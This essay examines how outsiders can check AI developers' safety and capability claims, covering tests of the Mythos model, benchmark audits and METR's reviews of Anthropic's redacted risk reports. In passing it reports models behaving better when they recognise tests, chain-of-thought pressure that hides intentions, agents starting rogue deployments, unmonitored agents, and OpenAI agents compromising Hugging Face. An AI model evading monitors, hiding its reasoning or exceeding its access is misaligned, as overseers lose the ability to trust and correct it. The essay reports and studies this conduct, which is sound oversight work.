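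*AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, the security company Tenable's account of more than 500 hours of testing, concludes that the results depended on the model and on the instructions, tools and expert supervision around it. To separate the model's effect from the others, a partner would have to test an older model with the same team, tools and budget.

Results also vary between projects. Mythos reported five flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, found that three were false alarms, one was a bug with no security consequences and one was a real vulnerability. Other AI tools had already searched curl thoroughly, so there may have been few flaws left to find.

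### Reproduction with public models

If public models can do what Mythos did, withholding Mythos does little to stop attackers. A week before Schneier and Lie's essay, Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* described a test of whether public models can do this. Fort works at AISLE, a company with a competing system for finding flaws.

Fort gave eight small or cheap models the piece of code that contained the FreeBSD flaw and asked them to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models process). The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model worked it out completely and another partly.

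A reader then pointed out that one of the successful models also reported a flaw in the patched FreeBSD code. Fort tested six models three times on each version. Every model found the flaw in the original every time, but only one consistently recognised that the patched version was safe, and three never did. Those three would have reported a flaw in the original code even if there had been none.

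Fort says the experiment does not show that public models could find these flaws in a whole operating system or write working exploits. He had already selected the right piece of code, whereas Mythos searched hundreds of files. The choice of examples also made reproduction easier. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the exploits they could discuss were the simplest, because the more sophisticated ones used flaws that were still unpatched.

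Counting the new flaws each system finds is a fairer comparison. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* reports that AISLE and Anthropic each have three officially catalogued flaws in the public record for one FreeBSD release cycle. This is better evidence that others can match Mythos at finding flaws, though the numbers are small, both companies may have unpublished findings, and AISLE's system includes specialised software that an ordinary attacker would lack.

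The gap appears larger for writing exploits. ExploitBench, an academic test developed with Anthropic's support, measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into an attack. On flaws in part of the Chrome browser, Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scored 10.75, against 5.56 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 4.44 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Anthropic figures reported in iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. So the case for restricting Mythos was stronger for its ability to write exploits than to find flaws.

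### What patches and the later release showed

Once a flaw is patched, the developer can publish the details for outsiders to check, so slow patching delays the evidence. Patching has been slow so far. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing was fixed and that Anthropic was still asking for trust. Anthropic had already said in its own update that many maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down.

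About five months after the launch, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws. Garrity wrote it for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on such flaws. The ledger listed only 2,736 of the 26,153 findings Anthropic had counted. Maintainers had fixed 202 of the listed findings, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Garrity saw the high number of withdrawals as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that about 91% of findings were real.

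The ledger does not settle that question. About 9% of the entries were withdrawn, which fits Anthropic's figure, but 2,096 were still waiting for a confirmed fix, and maintainers could reject many of them.

Claude's severity ratings are a bigger problem for Anthropic. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Maintainers may play down faults in their own work, but they also know better whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, more than twice as many as the ledger.

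Releasing a model should allow a more direct check. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos. Eighteen days later, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced Fable 5, a public model of the same class. The two models share an underlying model, but Fable 5 passes requests on subjects such as cybersecurity to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which has some safeguards removed, only to selected organisations.

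The public could therefore test the safeguards much more easily than the ability that had worried Anthropic. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing before the release found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets past the safeguards in general. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly told Information Age's *Anthropic releases 'Mythos-level' chatbot to public* that Fable 5 sent every step of his hacking tests to Opus 4.8. Charles Guillemet of the security company Ledger expected attackers to get around the safeguards easily. If O'Reilly is right, the released version was safer to sell, but outsiders still could not measure the model's hacking ability.

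iTnews reports that Fable 5 also has a safeguard that makes the model less useful, without notifying the user, when it detects someone trying to build a competing frontier AI. An outside tester who gets a poor result on such work cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or the safeguard reduced its performance.

### How often developers' own scores hold up

Before any of these checks, a reader has to decide how far to trust a developer's numbers. Epoch AI, a research group, compared developers' scores for eight models released between 2023 and 2025 with its own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

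| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences from Epoch AI's results is statistically significant. Six of the seven developers that reported their own scores reported slightly higher ones than Epoch AI measured, which could be chance or a small bias. (Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that Mistral endorsed.) Because Epoch AI's results are uncertain, the comparison could only have detected gaps of roughly four to six points or more. It is good evidence against gross exaggeration on this test,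 but it covers only one test and one model per developer.

Anyone with access to a model can run the public GPQA Diamond test on it, so a developer that inflated its score would risk exposure. That risk is much smaller when the developer keeps both the test and the model private. Even an accurately reported private score can mislead if the developer chose a test that suits its case or stopped before trying hard to draw out a dangerous ability.

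The incentives also differ, because developers nearly always want a high score on a science test but may want either a high or a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities. A high score can help them advertise a model's power or justify keeping it closed, while a low one can help them avoid regulation or release the model sooner. To learn whether private scores are as reliable as public ones, an institute such as AISI would have to rerun a sample of developers' withheld tests and publish how much its results differed from theirs.

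## How an outside reviewer judges redactions

Someone outside the company has to read a redacted paragraph of a developer's risk report to judge whether there was a good reason to redact it. Outsiders can learn a lot about a model by testing it, but tests can't show whether a redaction was justified. The evaluator METR has read and judged Anthropic's redactions since 2025 and has published its verdicts.

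Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. However, AI companies give it access to their models and tokens to run them, and it also uses both for its own research.

### From a confidential draft to a published review

The first review covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assesses the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report describes itself as practice for obligations the company might later take on under its safety policy. Anthropic published it in October 2025 with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

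METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the procedure. On 20 August, a small METR team working under a nondisclosure agreement received the full draft, Anthropic's proposed redactions and the replacement text. Anthropic asked the team to comment publicly on the argument and the redactions without revealing anything confidential. The team could question staff in a shared chat channel. It also saw a draft of the internal review and unredacted samples of data from earlier tests.

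METR then asked for more detail on five subjects. One was whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, which would make its written reasoning a poor guide to what it will do. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report. Comparing the redacted and unredacted texts would not have revealed this problem, because Anthropic had not yet noticed it.

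METR revised its review and Anthropic revised its report in response to each other. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published one lists 3 and 9, a few of them new. Anthropic then checked the review for confidential information and changed nothing. This exchange improved the report, but the public saw only the disagreements that remained. For its next two reviews, METR published separate versions covering the original and the revised report, so readers could see which criticisms Anthropic had acted on.

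### The four criteria

METR judges redactions on four criteria. The failures in this table are invented.

| Criterion | What METR asks | What a failure would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of material did the developer remove, and how much? | The developer removes a whole chapter on monitoring to protect two sensitive sentences |
| Justification | Is the publicly stated reason for the redaction right? | A passage marked "public safety" describes an embarrassing test result |
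| Balance | Does the redaction fairly weigh the developer's legitimate interests against the public's interest in knowing? | A figure of slight use to competitors would show that most of the model's work goes unmonitored |
| Materiality | Does the redacted text bear on METR's disagreements with the report? | The public version reports no sign of hidden goals, but a redacted sentence admits that the model recognised the tests |

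Under scope, METR also checks whether the developer marked each redaction where it removed text. If a developer deletes a sentence without marking the deletion, readers don't know anything is missing.

The balance criterion is broader than the five-part test for security justifications, because a developer's legitimate interests include commercial ones. METR can therefore approve a redaction that serves only Anthropic's commercial interests. Its approval means that Anthropic had an acceptable reason, and readers have to check the label to see whether that reason was security.

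METR defines materiality more narrowly than most readers would. Read literally, its definition covers only redactions that bear on a disagreement, so it leaves out redacted information that persuaded METR to agree with Anthropic. In practice METR has reported such cases too, and rightly, because readers need to know when its agreement depends on information they cannot see.

A material redaction can still be proper. If the deciding fact is a method for making a weapon, the developer should withhold it and tell readers that the public version is incomplete. A public version that leaves a different impression from the private one is harder to defend. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example from August 2026. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, but wrote in the private version that it was plausible the overall figure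 was higher than two.

### October 2025: small redactions, two of them material

In the pilot report, Anthropic redacted technical details of how it filters training data and trains models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and how far some internal research had progressed. Its stated reasons were preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information. METR found that the redactions were small, that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, and that the redacted content fitted those reasons. It judged the redactions justified on balance because publishing the details would have done little for transparency or safety, or even done some harm.

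METR identified two sets of redacted details as material. One was an estimate of how much more effective compute Anthropic had used for Claude Opus 4 than for an earlier model. Effective compute is the amount of calculation, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The other set concerned the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, which METR relied on in agreeing that the risk from Opus 4.1 was also low.

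METR recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had redacted on these points. The final report stated that METR had received the estimate and some details about Opus 4.1, but did not give the estimate itself. METR thought this appropriate, but acknowledged that it could not directly verify the estimate. The public therefore had to trust METR's judgement on this point, which itself depended on trusting Anthropic.

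### March 2026: five redactions and their labels

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It contains METR's most specific comments on redactions. There were five redactions, each with a footnote giving the reason.

Anthropic had labelled four of the redacted passages "intellectual property protection". METR accepted these labels overall, but noted that one of the passages contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. Accepting the label for that passage was lenient, because almost any unwelcome fact about a product could be commercially sensitive, whereas intellectual property is limited to what a company has created or owns.

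The fifth label was "public safety reasons", which METR would have changed to "public safety and operational security reasons". Operational security usually means protecting an organisation's own systems and procedures. The original label led readers to think Anthropic was withholding the passage only to protect the public, when it was also protecting itself. The two aims can overlap, since a thief who gets past the company's defences could steal a dangerous model, but a reviewer would need different evidence for each.

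METR concluded that disclosing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic and would not greatly improve the public's understanding of the risk. It added that Anthropic could publish some information from one passage with little downside, which means that redaction was broader than it needed to be. METR did not identify the passage, so readers can't press Anthropic to shorten the redaction.

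The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, and its main objections were to evidence Anthropic had published. For example, METR thought the model might behave better in tests because it recognised them as tests. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

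Anthropic's check of the review led METR to make one change, rewording a minor point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from the previous model in scale and training.

### May 2026: nothing redacted, but much unpublished

Anthropic began issuing general risk reports every three to six months under a new version of its safety policy. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that the company promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public outside review of these reports.

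METR reviewed one section of the first such report, from February 2026. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report had no specific redactions for it to comment on. But the argument relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including internal tests, monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a staff survey that the report only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published this evidence.

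The survey was the main evidence. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR obtained the questions and found that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The result would therefore have been the same whether all 16 employees put the chance at 45% or at zero.

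Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR thought this could push people towards answers implying less risk, though it had no reason to think there had been strong pressure in this case. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted that person as a no. METR listed the miscount as a significant issue in its original review and expected Anthropic to correct it.

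Anthropic's summary of the survey omitted these faults without marking a redaction. Anthropic evidently saw no great danger in disclosing them, since it let METR publish the wording of the questions. If METR had looked only at marked redactions, it would have found nothing wrong.

METR agreed with the report's conclusion but judged the evidence in the report inadequate to support it. It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. A model that only employees can use has no record of public use, so the quality of the developer's own evidence matters much more.

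### October 2026: withheld examples that counted against Anthropic

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's review of the main safety argument in the August 2026 report. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models' abilities were still limited. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

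Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led the outside reviewers to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. These examples weakened Anthropic's case, whereas the material redactions in the pilot had supported it.

Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since details of how monitoring fails could help someone evade it. That would not be a reason to withhold the general point. Jurkovic and colleagues stated that point publicly without giving the examples, and Anthropic did not redact or veto their review, though it had the right to do either. The company could have included a similar summary in its own report.

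About two weeks later, in METR's report on how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### What the developer never wrote down

A reviewer can compare a redacted passage with the original, but this comparison won't reveal information that the developer left out of both versions.

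METR learned of several such omissions in March 2026, when Anthropic mentioned them in answer to questions. Anthropic had published results from an experiment on how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed faults in the report's other experiments. METR published this reaction, so readers know that the experiment had problems but not what they were.

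In the same review, METR withdrew an objection after receiving a private explanation of why the model had become less likely to refuse to help with safety research. Readers don't learn what the explanation was. METR said it had not reviewed whether Anthropic should have put each of these private facts in the report.

The best tool METR has described for finding omissions is the assurance checklist from its 2025 pilot, a list of assumptions that Anthropic had to confirm or decline to confirm, with a short explanation. One assumption was that Anthropic had shared everything it knew about the model that researchers would consider essential for estimating the upper limit of its dangerous abilities. A company that confirms this while withholding such information makes a false statement, which is riskier than staying silent.

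METR also asked Anthropic to let employees read its answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It then sought interviews with employees who had not read them, to see whether their accounts matched the answers. Anthropic invited volunteers, and METR could also contact other staff privately. But by the time it published, METR had interviewed only one employee. That person's beliefs were broadly consistent with the answers, but one interview is weak evidence about a large company. Anthropic's answers remain private.

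There is some evidence that Anthropic does not leave out everything that embarrasses it. Its August 2026 report, as discussed in thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, disclosed that the company had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and, in another case, that unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. An outside reviewer can't tell from these disclosures how many other incidents Anthropic left out or failed to notice.

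### Four companies in one report

METR tried a different arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a study of whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them hard to shut down.

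Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared private information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a confidential report for each company. The companies then decided which of their private facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, for information only, and made minor edits in response to comments.

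A company that disliked the joint report's conclusions could withhold its own facts but could not stop METR from publishing its opinion. METR therefore had more independence than in its reviews of Anthropic's reports in March, May and October 2026, when Anthropic could veto publication.

The report opens with a redaction summary statement, in which METR declares that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers can use it to judge whether the public argument is roughly the real one. But the statement covers only whether the redacted information was important. It would still be true if a company gave a poor reason, or none, for redacting a fact that mattered little to the conclusions.

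Those conclusions were about rogue deployments, but readers may have other questions. A customer might want to know which of the four companies monitors its agents best. METR let the companies anonymise their information and tried not to invite comparisons between them, so facts important to that customer may be missing.

METR openly acknowledged making concessions. It decided for itself which redactions were important enough to mention, and it did not note the removal of some interesting supporting details. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

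It also let any company leave unannounced at any time before approving the use of its information. Readers know that four companies stayed to the end, but not whether a fifth started and left. The company with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to leave.

### Reliance on one reviewer

METR does most of this work, so the public's understanding of developers' redactions depends heavily on its judgement. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company cannot revoke. Gyges was responding to Anthropic's plan to embed evaluators such as METR inside the company. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to decline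 the audit.

METR has publicly reported an error in Anthropic's survey, called the company's evidence inadequate and said that Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker from the inside, so the harshest version of this criticism does not fit METR's record. But we can't tell from its published criticism what else a more distant reviewer would have objected to, such as the four "intellectual property" labels that METR let pass.

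METR's expertise is also limited. In its May 2026 review, it said that it lacked the relevant expertise in fields such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where developers have the strongest security reasons for redacting. It did not review the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. METR is well placed to judge redactions that protect training details from competitors, but much less so to judge those that keep weapons information from terrorists.

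Qualified reviewers can disagree, as members of the US biosecurity board did over Fouchier's bird flu paper. The board published its vote, so the public knew it was divided, but METR usually issues a single verdict on each set of redactions. If a second organisation with the right specialists read the same passages and published its own verdict, readers could see how much the result depended on the reviewer.

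## What readers can conclude when the deciding evidence is redacted

In METR's reviews of late 2025 and March 2026, most of what Anthropic redacted had little influence on the conclusions. In November 2026, METR answered a much bigger question, whether AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind METR's answer. If AI is speeding up that development, dangerous abilities could arrive before safety researchers and legislators are ready.

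### What METR examined and found

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency gains, headcounts, staff surveys, and figures on the company's spending on running AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews.

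Anthropic refused a small number of requests for data, and the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers spent substantial time collecting and analysing data for METR. METR believed these two knew more about the subject than anyone else at the company. Relying on them was probably the quickest way to learn a lot in 11 weeks, but if they had misunderstood something, METR could easily have repeated the mistake.

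In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a clear measure of success. METR was very uncertain about the figure and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

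The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it doesn't account for uncertainty about the method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said that lower figure could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the apparent acceleration isn't real, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

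METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI had caused most of it, perhaps 80%. Some of the support for this guess comes from Anthropic's employees. Those using its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That is hard to reconcile with only a doubling of progress unless the employees were exaggerating or something other than their own work was limiting progress. METR called the surveys and interviews difficult to interpret.

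METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that might stop the acceleration within a year. It found no evidence of a significant one, but it was not confident in this conclusion because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more detailed information came in.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything in the public version that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and could say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. (Anthropic agreed to different terms for the METR staff it embedded in October, who can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.)

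METR said at the top of its report that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said its descriptions covered every redaction that mattered to the conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

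Readers can see the estimate of 1.9, its confidence interval and the results of other methods, so they can form their own view of how reliable it is. But they cannot rerun the tests on the unreleased models, which matter to the conclusion. The blog thezvi notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from a single jump with Mythos. Readers have much less evidence for judging the conclusions about bottlenecks, because Anthropic redacted that analysis.

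METR acknowledged that, for questions this important, the redactions leave the public depending on its judgment far more than it would like.

Readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. If Anthropic had redacted a single decisive number, an honest reviewer could report which conclusion it supported. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. The team still had significant disagreements at the end, according to METR's summary, which is available in German as uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Most of those who worked on the project, but not all, came to think that a doubling was likely. Another group of experts could read the same 100 pages and honestly reach a different answer.

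### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for its safety policy, defended the redactions more fully in a post on the day of publication, which ETV Bharat reproduced. He wrote that the details behind the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and called this a trade-off. He said that Anthropic had made the right call but was still assessing the pros and cons.

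McCandlish gave two reasons for withholding the details, one about racing between AI developers and one commercial. Either would lead Anthropic to redact nearly the same passages. He did not claim that criminals or terrorists could use the details.

Anthropic's concern about racing is serious, and the company has at least been consistent, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. It is hard to know how much the details would add to what rivals have already worked out. METR is better placed than almost anyone to judge, because it has also seen confidential material from OpenAI, Google and Meta. In its redaction summary, METR quotes Anthropic's reason but doesn't say whether it agrees.

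Concern about racing is also a reason to disclose the evidence, because governments are more likely to slow the race if they believe that progress is accelerating dangerously. The redacted pages held the best evidence of this, and an official who doubts METR's judgement has little else to consult. thezvi urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper. If legislators kept the report confidential, they could see the evidence without giving it to rivals.

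Anthropic might also have redacted less. It allowed the overall rate of the speedup to be disclosed, which would help a competitor far less than a description of the training methods behind it. Information that falls between these two is harder to judge. For example, an estimate of how much each kind of research contributed would help outsiders judge whether the acceleration will last, but it would also show a rival where to invest. Anthropic could have offered ranges or rankings instead of exact figures in such passages, but readers can't tell whether it tried to.

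Anthropic also did not say which redactions it would have made if fear of a race had been its only reason. It defended all the redactions together, while it was planning to sell shares to the public. Rapid progress attracts investors as well as alarming regulators, so Anthropic had commercial reasons both to reveal the acceleration and to hide it. It also had an obvious interest in keeping its methods from competitors, which would have been just as strong if nobody had worried about an AI race.

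The racing reason works less well for Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026. The public version put the speedup from AI below a factor of two, while the private version allowed that it might be higher. Learning of that uncertainty would hardly have helped a rival build a better model. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public statement was accurate as a best guess. But METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

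The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold meant to give early warning of this risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

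### The review of the Hugging Face incident

Three months earlier, METR had worked under similar terms at OpenAI. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two people from METR and one from Redwood did the work and published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

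OpenAI at first planned to host the reviewers for two days, from 29 to 31 July. In their first private report, the reviewers questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data it gave them, and OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. In their second report, they pointed out that the data were incomplete. OpenAI then hosted them for two more days in mid-August and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. During that visit, the reviewers discovered that they had mistaken one agent's name for a phase of a project.

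If the reviewers had published after the planned two days, they would have based their conclusions on partial records. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the visits, and the reviewers thought the broader data greatly strengthened their report. But they got the fuller transcripts only because they noticed that records were missing and OpenAI chose to provide them. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the reviewers saw no sign of redaction.

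OpenAI also had the right to redact anything that was not public. Citing intellectual property, it removed some figures and some background on how it had trained and used one of the models, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although the private report to OpenAI had contained more than 100. The reviewers paraphrased some of the others and marked each paraphrase. Readers can therefore see much of the evidence, but they depend on the reviewers' wording for the paraphrased passages, which matters when judging what a model intended. OpenAI's reason for these redactions was commercial, so they are not a sign that the passages were dangerous.

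The reviewers said that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers of the Hugging Face report therefore have much more information than readers of the November report on Anthropic, even though METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and only six days at OpenAI. METR learned more at Anthropic, but the public saw a smaller share of what it learned there.

The review also had limits unrelated to redaction. There were over a thousand very long transcripts, so the reviewers relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, and the reviewers could not rule out that it had misled them. The review did not cover OpenAI's investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging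 Face* (2026), but the reviewers had not seen it beforehand and did not vouch for it.

METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and the reviewers knew that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident. They acknowledged in a footnote that these considerations affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They also changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but stood by their substantive claims.

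Publishing this was unusually candid, but readers still don't know what a reviewer without such worries would have written. A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms for access". The commenter wanted outside investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash.

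### How far to move on a reviewer's word

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives a rough way to decide how much a reviewer's verdict should count when the evidence is secret:

odds after the verdict = odds before × (probability of the verdict if the claim is true ÷ probability of the verdict if it is false)

Before METR's report, informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic's models were improving at least 1.5 times as fast as before. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put it at 1.5 or more.

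Suppose a sceptic gives the claim a 30% chance of being true. Suppose also that METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false, because it might misread ambiguous evidence or miss something that Anthropic did not show it. Such a report is then four times as likely if the claim is true, so it raises the sceptic's odds from 3:7 to 12:7, a probability of 63%.

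The figures in this table are illustrative, and they ignore the evidence that METR was able to publish.

| Claim and reader | Belief before | Chance of this verdict if true | Chance of this verdict if false | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times as fast: a sceptic with only METR's word | 30% | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| At least 1.5 times as fast: a reader who already leaned towards it, with only METR's word | 60% | 80% | 20% | 86% |
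| At least 1.5 times as fast: a sceptic, after METR publishes all the evidence and other experts find no fault | 30% | 80% | 4% | 90% |
| No bottleneck within a year: an undecided reader with only METR's word | 50% | 70% | 40% | 64% |

On these numbers, METR's word is barely enough to change the sceptic's mind. Although METR may have seen evidence that would convince anybody, the sceptic's odds rise only fourfold, because METR would reach the same verdict by mistake one time in five. Publishing the evidence would let other experts catch most such mistakes, which would raise the sceptic's confidence from 63% to 90%. METR's verdict on bottlenecks moves the undecided reader less, because METR had changed its mind about them several times, which makes an error more likely.

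A reader could lower the 20% because METR's team, according to thezvi, had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was probably not just finding what it was looking for. The refused requests for data and METR's dependence on a few Anthropic staff are reasons to raise it. McCandlish's remark that many of METR's conclusions matched his own should make little difference, because METR's data came from his company.

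Newspapers around the world repeated METR's verdict, but it still counts as only one piece of evidence. A second reviewer's verdict would add more, and would take fairly little work, since the 100-page report already exists. A reviewer who read only that report could check METR's reasoning, but would have to go to Anthropic to check whether its data were complete.

The heavy redaction may be slight evidence that the acceleration is real, since a company with no useful methods has less to hide. The evidence can't be stronger than that, because a company about to sell shares would guard its methods whether they had doubled its speed or raised it by 10%.

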